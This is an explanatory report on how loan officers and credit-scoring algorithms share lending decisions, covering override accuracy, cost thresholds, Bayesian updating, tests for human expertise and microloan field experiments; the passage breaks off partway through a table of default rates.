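# When loan officers and algorithms disagree: evidence from lending experiments

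## How lenders use algorithms in loan decisions

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, or fail to repay a loan as agreed. Banks, online lenders and firms that sell goods on credit use these models. At many lenders, a loan officer sees the model's estimate and then decides whether to approve the application. The officer's judgement sometimes conflicts with the estimate, and the lender has to decide which should count.

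*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* (2025), a book chapter on credit scoring and its regulation, traces the use of algorithms in loan decisions to the 1930s, when lenders began to correlate applicants' attributes with default. Before then, lenders had relied on vague qualities such as "character". Credit registries, which hold records of people's debts and late payments, later became a main source of data. Over the last decade, machine learning has allowed lenders to use far more variables, including unexpected ones such as the brand of an applicant's phone or the number of typos in text messages.

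Estimates of how many lenders use AI in loan decisions vary with who is surveyed and what counts as AI. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), 26% of financial firms had fully deployed AI for credit risk and underwriting (the assessment of loan applications), and another 28% were piloting or developing it. These figures are self-reported, and the respondents included financial firms other than lenders.

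The number is much smaller among the large banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) drew on ten banks with AI credit scoring, roughly 67% of the large banks that reported such systems in production. This implies about 15 banks in total, while 110 large banks reported to the ECB for 2024, according to *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025). Definitions may explain part of the gap. Singh and colleagues note that it is still unsettled whether logistic regression, a standard technique in credit scoring, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. A bank with a conventional scorecard might report no AI and still show every officer a risk score.

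### From application to repayment

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) describes in unusual detail how a Chinese company made unsecured loans to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. The average loan was about 55,000 yuan ($8,000), and most ran for 12 to 24 months. The company had no algorithm at the time, so it is easy to see what part the officers played in the decision.

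A business owner fills in an application with personal details such as age and time at the current address. The lender obtains the owner's credit record from the central bank's system. Field employees visit the business, collect bank statements and accounts, and photograph the owner, the premises and any stock. A computer system then assigns the file at random to one of about 40 officers at headquarters. The officer can phone the applicant and the applicant's relatives or coworkers before deciding whether to lend and how much. A credit manager reviews the decision. Managers turned down 20% of the loans that officers had approved, generally because the company had limited funds, not because they doubted the officer. The process takes one to two weeks. The applicant can still decline the loan, as happened with 14% of approved loans. Otherwise, the lender pays out the money.

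Lenders that use an algorithm run it once the applicant's data are complete, usually before the loan officer's review. The model produces a risk score, either as a probability of default, such as 8%, or as a point on a scale. The lender uses a cut-off to turn the score into a recommendation, for example to approve applicants whose probability of default is below 10% and reject those above it. Some systems also recommend an amount, an interest rate and a term. The cut-off is a business choice, since a lender that charges high interest can tolerate more defaults. An officer may therefore accept the model's estimate that an applicant has a 12% chance of default but disagree with the cut-off and think the loan is worth making.

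The officer and the algorithm also use different information. Hard information is facts recorded as data, such as income, debts and repayment history. Liu's lender held 70 such variables on each applicant. Soft information is knowledge that is difficult to record as data, such as an impression from an interview or the reason for an unusual cash flow. Liu counts whatever an officer learns by telephone as soft information, and also the photographs, because officers interpret them differently. Officers told Liu that they made calls in about half of all cases, and a typical reason was a sudden jump in the applicant's cash flow.

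A lender could give its model some of what officers learn in conversation by asking them to grade each conversation and feeding in the grades. But somebody still has to hold the conversation, as Liu points out, and two officers may interpret the same answers differently, which makes their grades hard to compare.

Liu tested whether soft information has any value in loan decisions. For each officer, Liu trained a model to predict that officer's decisions from the hard information alone, then used the part the model could not predict as the measure of soft information. That part could also reflect mood or whim, but these should not predict repayment, and the unexplained part predicted it strongly. The officers made much poorer use of hard information. Liu identified 147 variables and categories with strong predictive power, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. These findings give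 lenders reason to consider both the officer's judgment and the algorithm's prediction, but they don't provide a general rule for which should prevail in a given case.

### Training a model on past loans

To build a scoring model, a lender starts with past loans that borrowers have either repaid or defaulted on. Each record holds the hard information the lender had on the day of the application, along with the outcome. Developers set some of these records aside and fit the model to the rest, called the training sample. Fitting means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible.

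In a logistic regression those numbers are weights. The model multiplies each variable by its weight and adds up the results, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where the x's are the applicant's data and the b's are the weights. It then converts z into a probability of default, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which always lies between 0 and 1. A variable with a positive weight, such as the number of recent late payments, raises the probability. The banks at the ECB's workshops mainly used models built from decision trees. A tree sorts borrowers through a chain of yes-or-no questions (any late payment in the past year? income above a certain level?) and assigns a risk to each resulting group. Trees can capture combinations of variables that a simple weighted sum misses. In Liu's example, education might matter more for repayment in some industries than in others.

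The developers then test the model on the records they put aside, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training sample and fail on new borrowers. Liu followed the same procedure with more than 30,000 loan contracts. For the loans outside the training sample, Liu reassigned on paper the loan sizes that officers had granted in each month, giving the larger loans to the borrowers with the lower predicted risk. The lender's estimated profit rose by at least 38%. This figure is an estimate because no borrower received the reassigned amount, and Liu had to work out separately how loan size affects repayment.

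A model of this kind captures only correlations. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* gives the example of someone who moves house often because a well-paid job requires it. If most successful borrowers in the training data rarely moved, the model will give this applicant a lower score, whereas a loan officer can ask about the moves and learn the reason. Past disadvantages can also persist in the data. Where unmarried women once faced legal or cultural obstacles, a model may still treat "unmarried woman" as a warning sign after those obstacles have gone.

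### Who makes the decision

Lenders divide the work between officers and algorithms in several ways. At one extreme, software approves or rejects the applicant without anyone looking at the file. The ECB found that banks often handle small retail loans this way. At the other extreme, the officer decides alone, as at the lender in Liu's study.

In an intermediate arrangement, the loan officer sees an algorithm's risk score or recommendation but makes the final decision. A decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override, whether the officer approves an applicant the algorithm would reject or rejects one it would approve.

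Other lenders let the officer adjust the algorithm's recommendation. If the algorithm proposes a credit limit of 10,000, for instance, the officer may raise or lower it, sometimes only within set bounds. Any change is strictly an override, but cutting the limit to 9,000 is a much milder disagreement than refusing the customer. The size of the changes therefore matters as well as their frequency.

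A lender may use several of these arrangements at once. Some of the banks at the ECB's workshops applied more human oversight to larger loans, riskier applications and more complex products. The banks spoke of keeping a "human in the loop", but for some this meant only that an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked, so the algorithm in effect made the decision alone.

### Why it is hard to tell who was right

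A lender can make a bad approval, which is a loan the borrower does not repay, or a wrongful rejection, which is the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid. The two errors seldom cost the lender the same amount, and wrongful rejections are much harder to detect. A bad approval appears in the accounts within months, but a rejected applicant has no loan to repay, so the lender cannot observe whether the rejection was a mistake. Liu's lender received about 32,000 applications a year and approved about 14,000. It could not tell from its own records how many of the roughly 18,000 rejected applicants would have repaid.

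For disagreements between officer and algorithm, the result is lopsided evidence:

| Algorithm's recommendation | Officer's decision | What the lender can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Repayment or default; no disagreement |
| Reject | Approve (override) | Repayment or default |
| Approve | Reject (override) | Nothing, since there is no loan |
| Reject | Reject | Nothing; no disagreement |

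Override accuracy is the share of overrides in which the human was right and the algorithm wrong. A lender can calculate it from ordinary records only for overrides that led to a loan, because it cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. It can therefore learn little from the records about the judgement of a cautious officer who mostly overrides by refusing applicants. A low default rate is not proof of good judgement either, since an officer can achieve one by refusing every applicant who seems slightly doubtful.

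Even when the outcome is visible, one loan reveals little about whether the officer or the algorithm judged better. Suppose the algorithm gives an applicant a 20% chance of default and recommends rejection, but the officer approves the loan and the borrower repays. The score may still have been right, because four out of five such borrowers should repay. But if officers approve 100 applicants with that score and 20 default, the officers have picked no better than chance. If only 8 default, they probably knew something that the model did not include.

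The missing outcomes also affect the model, because it is trained on approved loans. Suppose officers have long refused applicants with short credit histories unless a phone call went well. The only short-history borrowers in the data are then those who made a good impression, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of the rest. The missing outcomes also make the algorithm-only benchmark, the result the lender would have had by following every recommendation, less reliable. The algorithm would have recommended approving some people whom officers refused, so the benchmark depends partly on guesses about how those loans would have turned out.

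Researchers can use ordinary lending records to partly estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. They may assume that a rejected applicant would have behaved like an approved one with the same data, but this assumption fails if the officer had a good reason for the refusal that is not in the data. Estimates are more reliable when applicants are randomly assigned to officers, because each officer then sees the same mix of people on average. The repayment records of the additional borrowers whom a lenient officer approves then give some idea of how applicants refused by a strict officer would have repaid. There is no comparable evidence for applicants whom every officer would refuse.

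### Field experiments and experiments on past loans

A field experiment randomly varies conditions within people's real work. A lender might show the algorithm's recommendation to a random half of its officers, or randomly assign each new application to an officer or the algorithm. Because the assignment is random, the applicants in each group are alike on average, so a difference in results too large to be chance must come from how the decisions were made.

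This partly gets around the missing outcomes, because the lender can compare profit per application, counting every rejection as zero. Suppose officers receive 1,000 applications, approve 500 and earn 50,000, while the algorithm receives another 1,000, approves 600 and earns 54,000. Profit per loan is lower under the algorithm (90 against 100), but profit per application is higher (54 against 50). The officers' wrongful rejections reduce their total, even though the lender can't identify which applicants they wrongly refused.

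A field experiment that compares lending arrangements can show which works better, but not who was right about a particular rejected applicant. To find that out, the lender would have to grant loans at random to some people it would normally refuse, and bear the losses. Field experiments are also slow, since a two-year loan can take two years to default. And each one tests a particular algorithm with a particular group of officers and customers, so a result from small-business loans in one country may not apply to car loans in another.

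In an experiment on past loans, the researcher picks loans that a lender really made, hides the outcomes, and asks participants to approve or reject each application, with or without an algorithm's advice. Because the researcher knows who repaid, they can count both approvals of applicants who defaulted and rejections of applicants who repaid. Many people can judge the same file within an afternoon, which makes it easy to compare, for example, different ways of displaying a score.

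Experiments that use past loan files are less realistic than live lending. Every file comes from an applicant whom a lender approved, so rejected applicants never appear, and accuracy on these files may not match accuracy on all applications. Participants usually cannot telephone the applicant or visit the business, so they lack much of the soft information that gives officers their best reason to override an algorithm. These experiments may well underestimate what officers can add in live lending. Participants also risk none of the lender's money, although a researcher can pay them for accuracy. Decisions about loan amounts are harder to grade than decisions to approve or reject, because the known outcome applies only to the original loan. A borrower who repaid 20,000 yuan might have defaulted on 40,000.

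## When an override improves a loan decision

A loan is worth making if the lender can expect to profit from it. Suppose the lender gains G when a borrower repays and loses L when a borrower defaults, and let p be the applicant's probability of default. The expected profit is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when

p < G / (G + L)

A lender that gains 10 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default should approve applicants whose probability of default is below 10/70, or 14.3%. It can expect to earn 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 60 = 1.6 on an applicant with a 12% probability of default. It can expect to lose 4 on an applicant with a 20% probability, even though most such borrowers repay.

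Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gave the general form of this rule, which is to estimate the probability of each outcome and then choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Software often defaults to a 50% cut-off instead. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, criticises this cut-off using German credit data. There, accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one, so the system should refuse applicants whose probability of being a bad borrower is above 1/6, or 16.7%. An officer whose system still used the 50% cut-off could improve on its decisions by refusing the riskier applicants it approved, without knowing anything more about them.

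G and L also differ from loan to loan. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) makes the loss on a default proportional to the customer's credit line and calculates the profit lost by refusing a borrower from the loan's terms. It then adjusts the lost profit because the lender can lend the money to somebody else, who defaults at the average rate. This alternative matters when funds are short, as they were at the Chinese lender in Liu's study. If another applicant with a 10% chance of default wants the same loan, the lender can expect to earn 3 from that applicant and should no longer lend to the one at 12%.

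An officer who thinks the cut-off is wrong should raise it with the lender, because a change would affect every applicant. To override a single recommendation, the officer needs a reason to think that this applicant's risk differs from the score's estimate, or that this loan would earn or lose an unusual amount.

### Adding a new fact to the score

An officer can use odds to work out how far a new fact should move a risk score. A 20% probability of default means odds of 1 to 4, or one default for every four repayments. Suppose the officer telephones an applicant about a sudden fall in the bank balance and learns that the money went on stock for a signed order. Suppose also that, among applicants with this score, such an explanation is twice as common for those who later repay as for those who default. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then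 halves the odds of default to 1 to 8, which is a probability of 1/9, or 11.1%. This is below the 14.3% threshold, so the officer should change the rejection to an approval.

If the score already used a fact, the officer should not adjust the risk estimate for it. For example, an officer might notice that the applicant has never paid late and halve the odds of default, although the algorithm has already taken the repayment history into account. The risk is still 20%, so the loan will lose the lender 4 on average, but the officer expects it to earn about 2.

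A fact can also overlap with the score without being one of its inputs. Signed orders may be more common at businesses with healthy sales, and the algorithm may already use the sales figures. A signed order then separates repayers from defaulters less well among applicants with the same score than among applicants in general, so the officer should adjust the odds by less.

The further a score is from the threshold, the stronger a fact has to be to justify an override. Expressed as odds, the threshold is G to L, or 1 to 6 in this example. To approve an applicant with a score of 20%, the officer needs a fact more than 1.5 times as common among repayers as among defaulters. At 40%, the fact has to be more than four times as common. To refuse an applicant with a score of 2%, the officer needs a fact more than eight times as common among defaulters as among repayers. A forged bank statement might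 qualify, but most impressions from a telephone call are probably much weaker evidence. Officers can therefore do the most good near the threshold. In a study of fact-checking with AI, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) likewise found it best to automate the cases where the AI is confident and pass the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction.

### When officers count the same evidence twice

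*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it draws partly on facts the person has already considered. The model splits the effect of AI advice into the value of the AI's information to someone who combines it perfectly with their own, and a penalty for using the advice badly, which in this model comes from correlation neglect. If the penalty exceeds the value of the information, the advice makes decisions worse.

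The results depend on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, even someone who counts the shared facts twice decides better with the AI than without it. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a sufficiently accurate one helps. With high overlap, giving the person the AI's advice is never the best option. It is better for the person to decide alone while the AI is weak and for the AI to decide alone once it is strong. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. These results are theoretical, and the paper illustrates them with medical diagnosis. In lending, overlap is probably high where officers only reread the file that feeds the model, and lower where they phone or visit applicants.

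Trained professionals have made this mistake in an experiment. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied radiologists who received AI predictions (their abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information and didn't account for the correlation between the two. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky later attributed the underweighting more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI. Some lenders may prefer to reduce such errors by giving officers a simpler signal than a probability.

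### How overrides affect accuracy and profit

For this calculation, a decision is right if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. When the officer overrides a yes-or-no recommendation, exactly one of the two is right. Let d be the share of applications that the officer overrides and q the override accuracy. The officer corrects a mistake in a share dq of all applications and introduces one in a share d(1 − q). Compared with the algorithm-only benchmark, accuracy therefore changes by

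dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1)

Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Suppose an algorithm decides 900 of 1,000 loan applications correctly. If an officer overrides 60 of those decisions and is right in 60% of the overrides, the officer corrects 36 mistakes and introduces 24, which raises accuracy from 90% to 91.2%. If the officer instead overrides 200 decisions and is right in 40% of them, the officer corrects 80 mistakes and introduces 120, and accuracy falls to 86%.

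The second officer catches more than twice as many of the algorithm's mistakes but still lowers accuracy. Someone who overrode applications at random would be right only 10% of the time, because the algorithm is wrong on 10% of them. An officer who is right 40% of the time may well know something useful, but overrides too often. Because the algorithm makes only 100 mistakes here, anyone who overrides it more than 200 times must be wrong more than half the time, which lowers accuracy.

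Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, whereas this lender loses six times as much on a bad approval as it forgoes on a wrongful rejection. When the officer turns a rejection into an approval, the lender gains 10 if the officer is right and loses 60 if the officer is wrong. It breaks even at q = 60/70, or 85.7%. When the officer turns an approval into a rejection, the lender avoids a loss of 60 or forgoes a gain of 10, so it breaks even at q = 10/70, or 14.3%. The same overrides can thus have opposite effects on profit:

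| Overrides per 1,000 applications | Override accuracy | Overall accuracy | Change in profit if all are approvals | Change in profit if all are refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 60% | 91.2% | −1,080 | +1,920 |
| 200 | 40% | 86% | −6,400 | +3,600 |

When officers refuse applicants whom the algorithm would approve, they still have to pick out the ones who are riskier than their scores suggest. If the scores are correct and the cut-off is 14.3%, fewer than one in seven of these applicants will default, so refusing some of them at random loses the lender money. The lender will struggle to check whether an officer has chosen well, since refused applicants leave no repayment record.

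A high override accuracy can be just as misleading as a low one. If an officer approves applicants with a 20% predicted risk of default and 80% of them repay, the officer has done no better than picking among such applicants at random. The lender also loses money on these loans, because at this lender one default wipes out the gain on six repaid loans. For the same reason, a profitable algorithm has to reject many applicants who would have repaid.

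### Naive advice weighting

The odds calculation requires officers to separate what they alone know from what the algorithm has already used. People often simply average their own prediction and the algorithm's instead, using the same weights each time, whether or not they have valuable private information. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) call this naive advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

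Giving the officer's estimate the same weight in every case leads to mistakes. For two loan applications, the algorithm estimates a 20% risk and the officer estimates 10%. In the first, the officer has only read the same file more favourably, and the true risk is 20%. In the second, the officer has learned about the signed order, and the true risk is 11.1%. An officer who weights the two estimates equally gets 15% for both applications and rejects both, wrongly rejecting the second. An officer who puts 60% of the weight on their own estimate gets 14% and approves both, wrongly approving the first. No constant weight can get both decisions right, because the two estimates are the same in each case and only the reason for the officer's estimate differs.

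In an online experiment by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's at a constant rate, so they stayed too close to the algorithm when their private information was valuable and strayed too far from it when that information was not. This habit increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

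In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which inputs the algorithm used. This reduced prediction error by 25%, even though participants still could not see how the algorithm combined the inputs. A list of inputs is the same for every case, so it reveals less than an explanation of the factors behind a particular recommendation, but it lets people check whether the prediction already includes what they know. A third experiment steered participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, as in the odds calculation. This reduced error by 34%.

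Forecasting product demand is very different from lending, and the participants were not loan officers. A list of inputs may also help less in lending, because few officers would check all 70 variables at Liu's lender for every case, and the list would not show indirect overlap, such as the link between a signed order and the sales figures. Still, a lender can provide such a list cheaply, without changing its model.

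### Testing for expertise beyond the algorithm

All of this assumes that officers have some information the algorithm lacks. A lender cannot test this by comparing the officers' accuracy with the algorithm's, as *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows with a simple example. An outcome depends on two factors, and the algorithm has data on only one of them. The expert sees both, but sorts each only into good or bad and also makes random errors. The algorithm can be far more accurate than this expert, yet the expert's judgement still contains information about the missing factor. Liu's officers fit this description fairly well, since they used soft information well and hard information poorly.

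Alur and colleagues propose a test that uses cases with identical data. For lending, the analyst would find pairs of applicants with the same hard information and count the officer's mistakes across all the pairs. The analyst would then swap the officer's two judgements within each pair with a probability of one half, count the mistakes again, and repeat this a thousand times. If the officer's judgements reflect only the hard information and random error, swapping them should not change the number of mistakes on average. If nearly every swapped version contains more mistakes than the original, the officer must be telling apart applicants who look the same in the data.

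Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients who came to hospital emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They compared physicians' decisions about whether to admit each patient with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score based on nine characteristics. The physicians were right for 55% of patients. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60%. It would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed hospital care, while the physicians admitted 99%.

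The physicians nevertheless passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the physicians' two decisions would have changed the number of mistakes in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those the physicians had made the right choice for both patients. They may have asked, for example, about blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and are not part of the score. The result holds no matter how much worse one kind of error is than the other, because swapping two correct decisions always produces one error of each kind.

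The test would be harder for a lender to run because it needs an outcome for both applicants in a pair, and a refused applicant has none. The lender could instead ask officers to estimate the risk of every loan it grants, or have them judge past loans. Exact pairs are also rare when the lender records 70 variables for each applicant. The lender can pair applicants by risk score instead, but officers might then pass the test because they use the recorded data better than the algorithm does. In that case, the lender may only need a better model.

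A pass also doesn't prove that overrides are profitable. The officer with 200 overrides and an accuracy of 40% could pass and still make the lender's decisions worse. Officers can also influence the outcome they are predicting. If an officer lends less to a doubtful applicant, the smaller loan may be easier to repay, so repayment is weak evidence of the officer's foresight. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose help is meant to change how students do. It treats a pass as necessary but not sufficient for showing that advisers target their help expertly.

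In a follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) looked for the cases in which human judgement helps. Their method sorts cases into groups within which none of the available models can predict the outcome much better than chance. It then measures how well the expert's judgement predicts the outcome in each group and weights it accordingly. The judgement gets no weight in groups where it adds nothing, whereas a fixed average would give it the same weight in every group.

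They applied this to 500 chest X-rays, eight leading models and three radiologists, taking the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models at detecting a collapsed lung. But all eight models gave a positive result for the same 148 patients (29.6% of the sample), and in this group the radiologists did better than any model. They correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients without a collapsed lung, though they missed 7% to 27% of those who had one. Like the models, the radiologists had only the X-rays, so they must have seen something in the images that the models had not learned to detect.

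## The microloan experiments on disagreement, information and explanations

A loan officer who has information the algorithm lacks still has to judge correctly when to override it and when to follow it. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on how officers do this. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) studied a closely related question at a large Asian microloan company. Microloans are small loans, often made to people with little or no credit history. In both studies, the researchers varied how much officers knew about an applicant and whether they saw an explanation of the algorithm's recommendation.

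The freely available accounts of this work are the two abstracts, short summaries by Tian Lu, who co-wrote both papers, and two news articles from Lu's employer, Arizona State University (ASU). These show the main features of the designs and the direction of the results, but they give few figures, all of them about Lu and Zhang's paper.

### Two decisions on each application

Wang, Zhang and Lu gave officers either limited or rich information about an applicant, and either showed or withheld the algorithm's explanation. In all four conditions, the officer first decided alone, then received the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision, according to Lu's research page *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*.

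The researchers could therefore compare three decisions on the same application: the officer's first decision, the algorithm's recommendation and the officer's final decision. An invented example with 1,000 applications shows where a gain can come from:

| | Applications | Officer's first decision right | Algorithm right | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and algorithm agree | 800 | 760 | 760 | 760 |
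| They differ, and the officer switches | 150 | 25 | 125 | 125 |
| They differ, and the officer overrides | 50 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 900 | 920 |

These officers make 100 more correct decisions than on their first attempts by switching when they disagree with the algorithm. They make only 20 more correct decisions than the algorithm, all from the 50 cases where they override it. The example leaves out officers who first agree with the algorithm and then change their minds, perhaps because its explanation looks wrong.

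The real officers' final decisions were also better than both their first decisions and the algorithm's recommendations. Lu counts both correct approvals and correct refusals. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the journal editors' overview of the issue containing the paper, the gain occurred in all four conditions. Showing the explanation increased the gain when officers had rich information and reduced it when their information was limited.

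In their abstract, Wang, Zhang and Lu do not identify the lender or the type of algorithm, give the number of officers and applications, or explain how they assigned either to conditions. The special issue closed to submissions in December 2022, a few weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, so the experiment almost certainly used a conventional prediction model rather than a chatbot.

Officers asked to decide twice may put less effort into the first decision if they know that advice and a second chance are coming, which would make officers working alone look worse than they are. They may also defend their first decision because they have committed to it. At a lender that shows the recommendation from the start, officers might override it less often and in different cases.

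The researchers also needed repayment outcomes for applicants whom an officer or the algorithm would have refused. They could have lent to everyone for a while, used past loans or estimated the outcomes. The abstract does not include the method, so it is hard to judge how much of the measured gain would occur in ordinary lending.

### How much disagreement helps

An officer who never overrides the algorithm gets exactly the algorithm's results, so any gain over it requires some disagreement. Wang, Zhang and Lu found that disagreement had a sizeable but nonlinear effect on the gain. Lu explained in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from the relatively few cases in which officers corrected its mistakes, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

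A calculation shows why this is likely at any lender with a good algorithm. Suppose an officer starts with the cases where the evidence against the algorithm is strongest, and is right in 30 of the first 40 overrides. That adds 20 correct decisions. The evidence is weaker in the next 40 cases, and the officer is right in 20, which adds nothing. The officer is right in only 10 of the 40 after that, which reduces the number of correct decisions by 20 and cancels the original gain. The officer would have done best to stop between 40 and 80 overrides.

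A lender can't use this experiment to set a target override rate. The abstract does not include the rate at which the gain was largest, and that rate would differ elsewhere because a more accurate algorithm makes fewer mistakes for loan officers to correct.

Wang, Zhang and Lu found that differences in how officers and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not increase the gain, although officers who think least like the algorithm might be expected to help most by noticing what it misses. If the additional overrides made no difference to accuracy, about half of them must have been wrong.

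One reason may be that some officers neglect useful data, as those in Liu's study did. Such officers will often disagree with an algorithm that uses the data, and the algorithm will usually be right when they do. In the invented example above, the algorithm is right on 140 of the 200 applications where the officers' first decisions differ from its own.

### Algorithm self-contradiction

Officers were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and their disagreement was more likely to improve the decision, when its recommendation showed high levels of what Wang, Zhang and Lu call algorithm self-contradiction. Lu described this to ASU News as an explanation that appears "internally inconsistent", in which the factors the algorithm highlights do not fit together. The researchers' abstract does not include a formula for it.

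Lu's description fits more than one situation. Some highlighted factors may point towards default and others towards repayment. Or they may all point towards repayment while the algorithm recommends rejection, which can happen if an explanation lists only the largest factors and many small ones together outweigh them.

In an invented example of the former situation, a lender uses logistic regression and rejects applicants whose probability of default is above 14.3%. An average applicant has a 10% probability of default. Each fact about an applicant raises or lowers z, the weighted sum from which the model calculates this probability.

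Three mildly unfavourable facts about applicant A raise z by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Applicant B has several late payments, which raise z by 1.5, and a high, steady income, which lowers it by 1.0. In both cases z rises by 0.5, the probability of default is 15.5%, and the algorithm recommends rejection. A's factors all raise z, while B's largely cancel out, with changes that total 2.5 in size but a net rise of only 0.5.

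B's rejection therefore depends on a small difference between two large effects. Suppose the model overestimates the effect of late payments for people like B, and the correct effect is 1.2. B's probability of default is then 11.9%, and the lender should approve the loan. If the model overestimates the effect of A's largest factor by the same proportion, A's probability falls only to 15.0%, and rejection is still correct.

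The conflict also gives the officer a reason to check when B paid late. If B was unemployed at the time and has since found a well-paid job, the late payments probably deserve less weight than they have in the model, but they may deserve more if B is paying late despite the high income. An officer should therefore examine a self-contradictory application closely, but still needs a fact that resolves the contradiction.

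Wang, Zhang and Lu's evidence for this mechanism is limited because they controlled the amount of information and the display of the explanation, but not self-contradiction, which varied from one application to the next. Self-contradictory recommendations may be more common among borderline applicants, for whom the algorithm makes more mistakes anyway. Officers could then do better on these cases without noticing any inconsistency in the explanation.

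In two of the four conditions, officers did not see the explanation. They might still have hesitated because they noticed late payments and a high income in the applicant's file. Lu told ASU News that officers were better at detecting inconsistencies when they could see the explanation. Showing it hardly changed how often they disagreed, but it made their overrides more selective and more effective. This account is hard to apply to officers with limited information, because by Lu's own summary the explanation reduced the gain for them. Lu may have been describing the average effect or the officers with rich information.

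### Fewer wrongful rejections

According to Lu, the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad approvals. Lu attributes this to corrections in individual cases rather than a shift in overall approval standards. Approving more people would also reduce wrongful rejections, but it would normally lead to more bad loans.

ASU News described the officers' decisions as "fairer" as well as more accurate. In the interview, Lu connected fairness with wrongful rejections, which harm people who would have repaid. Fairness in this sense is different from equal treatment of men and women, or of other groups of applicants.

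A lender may not profit from approving more loans even if bad approvals do not increase significantly. The microlender in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), which may be the same company, charges about 18% interest a year. At that rate, a lender gains at most 18 on a one-year loan of 100 repaid in full at the end, and can lose up to 100. To break even, it needs about 85% of any additional borrowers to repay if the rest repay nothing.

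Suppose officers approve 40 applicants whom the algorithm would reject. If 36 of them repay, the lender earns 36 × 18 − 4 × 100 = 248. If only 33 repay, it loses 106. Three more defaults would be hard to distinguish from chance in an experiment with hundreds of loans, but here they turn a profit into a loss. To find out whether the overrides were profitable, the lender would need to know how many of these loans were actually repaid and how many defaulted.

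### Did the researchers encourage officers to disagree?

Wang, Zhang and Lu varied the amount of information and whether officers saw the algorithm's explanation. Neither the abstract nor Lu's summary includes a condition in which anyone urged officers to be more sceptical. ASU News nevertheless reported that officers made better decisions "when they were encouraged to critically evaluate" the algorithm's recommendations, which does not match this design. When the interviewer asked how Lu had encouraged "structured disagreement", Lu replied that the researchers had varied whether officers could see the algorithm's main explanatory signals.

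The experiment does not support telling loan officers to challenge the algorithm more often, as a lender might if it took the news article literally. Such an instruction could easily increase the number of overrides without making them more accurate, and the harm from excessive disagreement is a reason to be wary of it.

Two newer microlending experiments come closer to testing encouragement. Lu's research page lists both as under review. In *Responsible Engagement*, Lu, Thomas Ware and colleagues used a prompt that presented the loan officer as the main authority in the decision. Officers who received it processed information more deeply, were more discerning in using the algorithm's recommendations and felt more responsible. The researchers report that the prompt did not make decisions worse, which is a weaker result than showing that it improved them.

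In *Empathic Algorithm Collaboration*, the same researchers guided officers to take applicants' perspectives and consider their circumstances. Officers deliberated more carefully, and their decisions became more accurate. Because the guidance focused on the applicant, this result does not show that a general appeal to distrust the algorithm would work.

### Rich information combined with explanations

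Lu and Zhang looked for conditions under which officers think harder about a recommendation. They started from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking. They expected officers to think more analytically when a task was demanding, so they varied the amount of information. They also expected people to look for a model to follow when they think deeply, so they provided one in the form of the algorithm's explanation.

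The abstract describes a two-stage field experiment but not what happened in each stage. The researchers varied the amount of information, whether officers and the algorithm worked together, and whether officers saw explanations. The most detailed account is *Better together* (2025), a W. P. Carey News article from Lu's business school. Lu's *Research Paper Map* lists the article as coverage of this paper.

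With limited information, officers saw 12 facts that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. With rich information, they saw about 60 more. These included details that most loan officers never see, such as purchases of alcohol and tobacco, online shopping, phone use, spending on gaming cards, and location data showing how often the applicant visited places like shopping malls, cinemas and hospitals.

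W. P. Carey News gives the following default rates:

| Who decided | Information on each applicant | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, before the lender introduced AI | Not stated | 12.8% |
| Officers alone | Rich | 10.6% |
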